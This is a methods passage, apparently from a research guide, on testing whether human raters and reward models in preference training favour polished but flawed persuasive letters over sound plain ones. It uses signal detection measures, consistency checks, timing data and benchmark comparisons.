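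Testing whether time pressure reduces accuracy more on conflict pairs than on pairs whose texts are equally polished means comparing two drops in accuracy rather than two percentages. This requires four groups instead of two, and roughly twice as many judgments in each group. Nahar and colleagues calculated that they needed 470 people to detect a small difference of this kind between their source labels.

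### Ratings of single texts

Some tasks show raters one letter at a time and ask whether its argument is sound. Raters who accept more flawed letters when the prose is polished may have become worse at telling good arguments from bad, or they may have become readier to say yes to anything polished. Signal detection analysis separates the two with a pair of formulas:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

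c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) ÷ 2

Here the hit rate is the share of sound letters that raters accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of flawed letters they accept, which is the same as the false positive rate. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for raters who accept sound and flawed letters equally often. The threshold, c, is negative for raters who lean towards accepting. An invented example:

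| Letters | Sound ones accepted | Flawed ones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Polished | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Polish slightly lowers raters' sensitivity, but its main effect is to loosen their threshold for accepting a letter. If only the threshold had changed, raters would have accepted 93% of the polished sound letters and 53% of the polished flawed ones. The looser threshold therefore accounts for 23 percentage points of the 30-point rise in false alarms.

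Single ratings can't show whether a looser threshold means that polish makes every letter seem sounder or that raters apply a laxer standard to polished letters when they judge them alone. Conflict pairs can help distinguish these explanations. Under the standard model, raters with these figures should choose the plain, sound letter about 66% of the time if polish makes letters seem sounder, and about 80% of the time if the laxer standard disappears when the two letters are side by side.

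When a rater accepts none or all of the flawed letters, the z-score of their false alarm rate is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of letters, so a rater who accepts none of ten flawed letters has a false alarm rate of 4.5%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction for people guessing whether a teammate is an AI. Computing d′ for each rater is also better than computing it from pooled answers, because mixing strict and lenient raters makes sensitivity look lower than it is.

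Raters' thresholds can move during a session for reasons unrelated to the texts. In the experiment by Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri, the threshold c fell between the first and second halves by 0.23 among people told to follow their first impressions and by 0.14 among those told to be careful, which means both groups became more willing to call an argument strong. The letters should therefore appear in random order, or a shift like this could be mistaken for an effect of whichever kind of letter came later.

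A researcher can also check whether the analysis suits the raters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests language models that judge whether a text is by an AI, and changes only the order of the answer options or the stated share of AI texts (20%, 50% or 80%). If the analysis is suitable, such changes should shift the threshold but not sensitivity (d′). With human raters, a researcher could vary the share of letters that the instructions say are flawed. If d′ changed much, it would not be a stable measure of how well people follow arguments.

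### What attention checks and repeat ratings can show

An ordinary attention check, such as the mismatched responses that Hosking and colleagues planted, is an extreme version of an easy pair. A rater who isn't reading at all would fail it, but raters with the hurried weights above would pass. If researchers use it to exclude people, they should run it before the time limits begin, because excluding more people from the hurried group afterwards would undo the random assignment.

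Agreement can't replace conflict pairs either, since raters can agree on the flawed letter as often as on the sound one. Ghafouri and colleagues look instead at how consistent each rater is, and propose four checks of whether a rating reflects a real preference. Raters should judge the same item alike at different times, judge equivalent items alike when the wording changes, make the same choice when two responses swap places, and take similar positions on related items. For the first three, the measure is simple:

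consistency = repeated judgments that match ÷ all repeated judgments

Someone who chooses between two texts by tossing a coin scores about 50%. On a 100-point scale, the researchers treat answers within about 15 points of each other as matching.

PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, includes 683 cases in which a rater scored two nearly identical items. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harmful requests, one person rated a request for help sabotaging a reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

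The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases with identical items and concluded that 25 reflected no real preference. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they had selected the 44 for their large differences. But raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so ordinary carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

A rater who thinks "better argued" means "better written" could pass all four checks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking for consistency cannot reveal a criterion that people consistently misread, and suggest interviews or comparisons between groups of raters. Conflict pairs test for this more directly, since this rater would repeatedly choose the polished letter.

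Repeat ratings are still useful for estimating random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If there were no ties, a rater with an 80% chance of choosing a particular response each time would also match their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

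Participants kept 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain it. If the difference is real, a developer who reduces every answer to a binary label treats some nearly random choices like firm ones. That study used only the firmer judgments for its main tests. In preference data for persuasive writing, the same rule could remove conflict pairs that a careful rater found close and keep those on which a careless rater was sure.

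### Response times

Timing data can expose answers given too quickly for the rater to have read the texts. Nobody can read two 100-word letters in three seconds, and a batch of answers that fast is good reason to discard a rater's work. Timings also show whether a short time limit reduced the time raters spent reading.

Response times are much less helpful for grading plausible answers, since errors can take longer than correct judgments, as they did in Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri's study of fallacies. Wu found that raters took about as long to justify choices they had never made as choices they had made, and wrote explanations of about the same length. Even a clear difference in time can have several causes. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study took about three minutes less when the comments were labeled as written by a person, with or without AI assistance. They may have relied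 more on first impressions, as the researchers suggest, or found less to object to.

Timestamps for whole sessions may be more informative, because they show how long people have worked and when they paused. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using them to check for drifting preferences. A developer could insert conflict pairs at random points in a shift. If raters chose the sound letter less often in the third hour than in the first, differences between the texts could not explain the change.

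### Giving the reward model the same pairs

A reward model can score the same four letters on every topic. The difference between two letters' scores then replaces the log-odds in the regression, and the terms for conditions and rater deviations drop out. Score differences are more useful than a count of wins, which can make a tiny preference look absolute.

Scores from different reward models have no common unit, so a comparison with human raters should use the ratio of the fluency weight to the soundness weight. If raters have weights of 0.5 for fluency and 2 for soundness, their ratio is 0.25. A reward model with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 has a ratio of 0.75. It still scores the sound letter higher in a conflict pair, but relative to soundness, it weights fluency three times as heavily as the raters whose preferences it was trained on.

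*RM-Bench* (2024), a public benchmark, already does something similar with three correct and three incorrect responses to each prompt. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the responses come in a concise style, a detailed plain style and a detailed style with formatting, and every correct response is compared with every incorrect one. In the hard comparisons, the correct response has the simpler style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. In 2024, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance on the hard comparisons. Newer models may do much better. The benchmark's prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, but there is no category for persuasive writing.

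Statistical adjustment takes less work than writing new texts. *WorldPM* (2025) measures each response's length, counts its lists, headers and bold passages, and uses regression to separate the influence of these features from the difference in reward scores. This works for features that a program can count. It would make no difference to the letters about Mill Lane, which have no formatting and are nearly the same length.

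### Testing changes to the rating task

The obvious changes are to ask raters about reasoning separately, let them say they are unsure, give them more time, train them, or have experts review their work. Some evidence supports each change, mostly from other tasks. A developer can test any of them by applying it to a random half of the raters and checking whether the weight on soundness, b_s, goes up.

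Asking raters to judge an argument's premises separately from its reasoning may work better than asking separate questions about logic and style, which did not separate the two in Gienapp and colleagues' data. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri cite a 1996 study by Shaw, in which people asked to find fault with arguments tended to question the premises and overlook whether they supported the conclusion. People did better when they rated separately how believable the premises were and how strong the argument was. Raters of the letter about Harwick could first say whether they believe its figures, then whether the figures show that the closure worked, and only then choose. Wu similarly recommends making raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this.

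Giving raters an "unsure" option can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey responses shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants called the responses "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments. The option removes guesses, but it can make a shared bias look stronger. Suppose that of 100 raters judging a conflict pair, 20 see the flaw, 50 firmly prefer the polished letter and 30 can't decide. If everyone must choose and the undecided raters' guesses split evenly, 35% of the labels favour the sound letter. With an "unsure" option, 20 of the remaining 70 labels do, or 29%. Researchers should therefore report unsure answers as a separate outcome.

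Giving raters more time is the easiest change to test, because the three-minute condition already does this. The results from the exam newsletters and from Wen and colleagues' evaluators give only modest reason to hope that it will help.

The evidence for training is better, though little of it comes from preference rating. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri cite research in which people were better at recognising fallacies in real examples if they were familiar with fallacies or were told to consider the opposite point of view. Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of raters could partly reduce the influence of first impressions.

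Counting only the flaws raters catch can make training look more effective than it is. Suppose that raters accept 90% of the sound polished letters and 60% of the flawed ones before a course, and 78% and 40% afterwards. They catch more flaws after the course, but only because they have become more suspicious of all the letters. Their d′, which measures how well they tell sound letters from flawed ones, is 1.03 both times. Testing them on kinds of flaw that the course left out is also useful, since they may have learned to recognise only the examples.

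Developers should send experts a random sample of the pairs on which raters agree, as well as pairs on which they disagree. Expert review costs the most, so developers may be tempted to send only the disagreements, but experts would then miss the errors that all the raters share. If each of five independent raters has a 73% chance of choosing the flawed letter, all five will choose it in about 21% of conflict pairs, and no expert would see those. Experts will not always agree with one another, as the low alphas for cogency showed, but they can at least explain to each other which step they reject.

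### Planted and natural flaws

A flaw that a researcher plants is usually one clear mistake in an otherwise careful text. Natural flaws can be vaguer, come several at a time or depend on something the writer never mentions. Expert screening makes the planted flaws even less like natural ones, because it removes the arguments on which experts disagree, which are presumably the hardest for raters to judge. Chen and colleagues chose short, self-contained fallacies from educational websites to keep a demanding task manageable. Results from such examples may overstate how well people would judge a whole letter.

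The detector that Wen and colleagues tested worked far better on planted flaws than on those that arose through RLHF, which suggests that the difference between the two matters. People might show a smaller gap or none, but that isn't a safe assumption.

Researchers can reduce the problem by starting with flawed letters instead of planting flaws in sound ones. They can collect persuasive letters written by a current model, ask experts to find those with faulty reasoning, and have an editor repair each fault with the smallest possible change. The flaws then occur naturally, though the sound versions are artificial. Using both methods would show whether raters treat natural and planted flaws alike. The repaired letters need the same checks for giveaways, since a sentence added by an editor may stand out.

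Raters who find a mistake in every second letter will soon start looking for mistakes, which they might not do in ordinary work. A developer could instead scatter a few test pairs through normal batches, though collecting enough judgments will then take longer.

Experts should also review a random sample of real pairs to estimate how many are conflict pairs, in which one text is polished but flawed and the other is sound but less polished. Researchers need that figure to turn an error rate on test pairs into an estimate for the whole dataset. If 10% of real pairs were conflict pairs and raters chose the flawed text in 73% of them, about 7% of all labels would favour the flawed text in a conflict pair.
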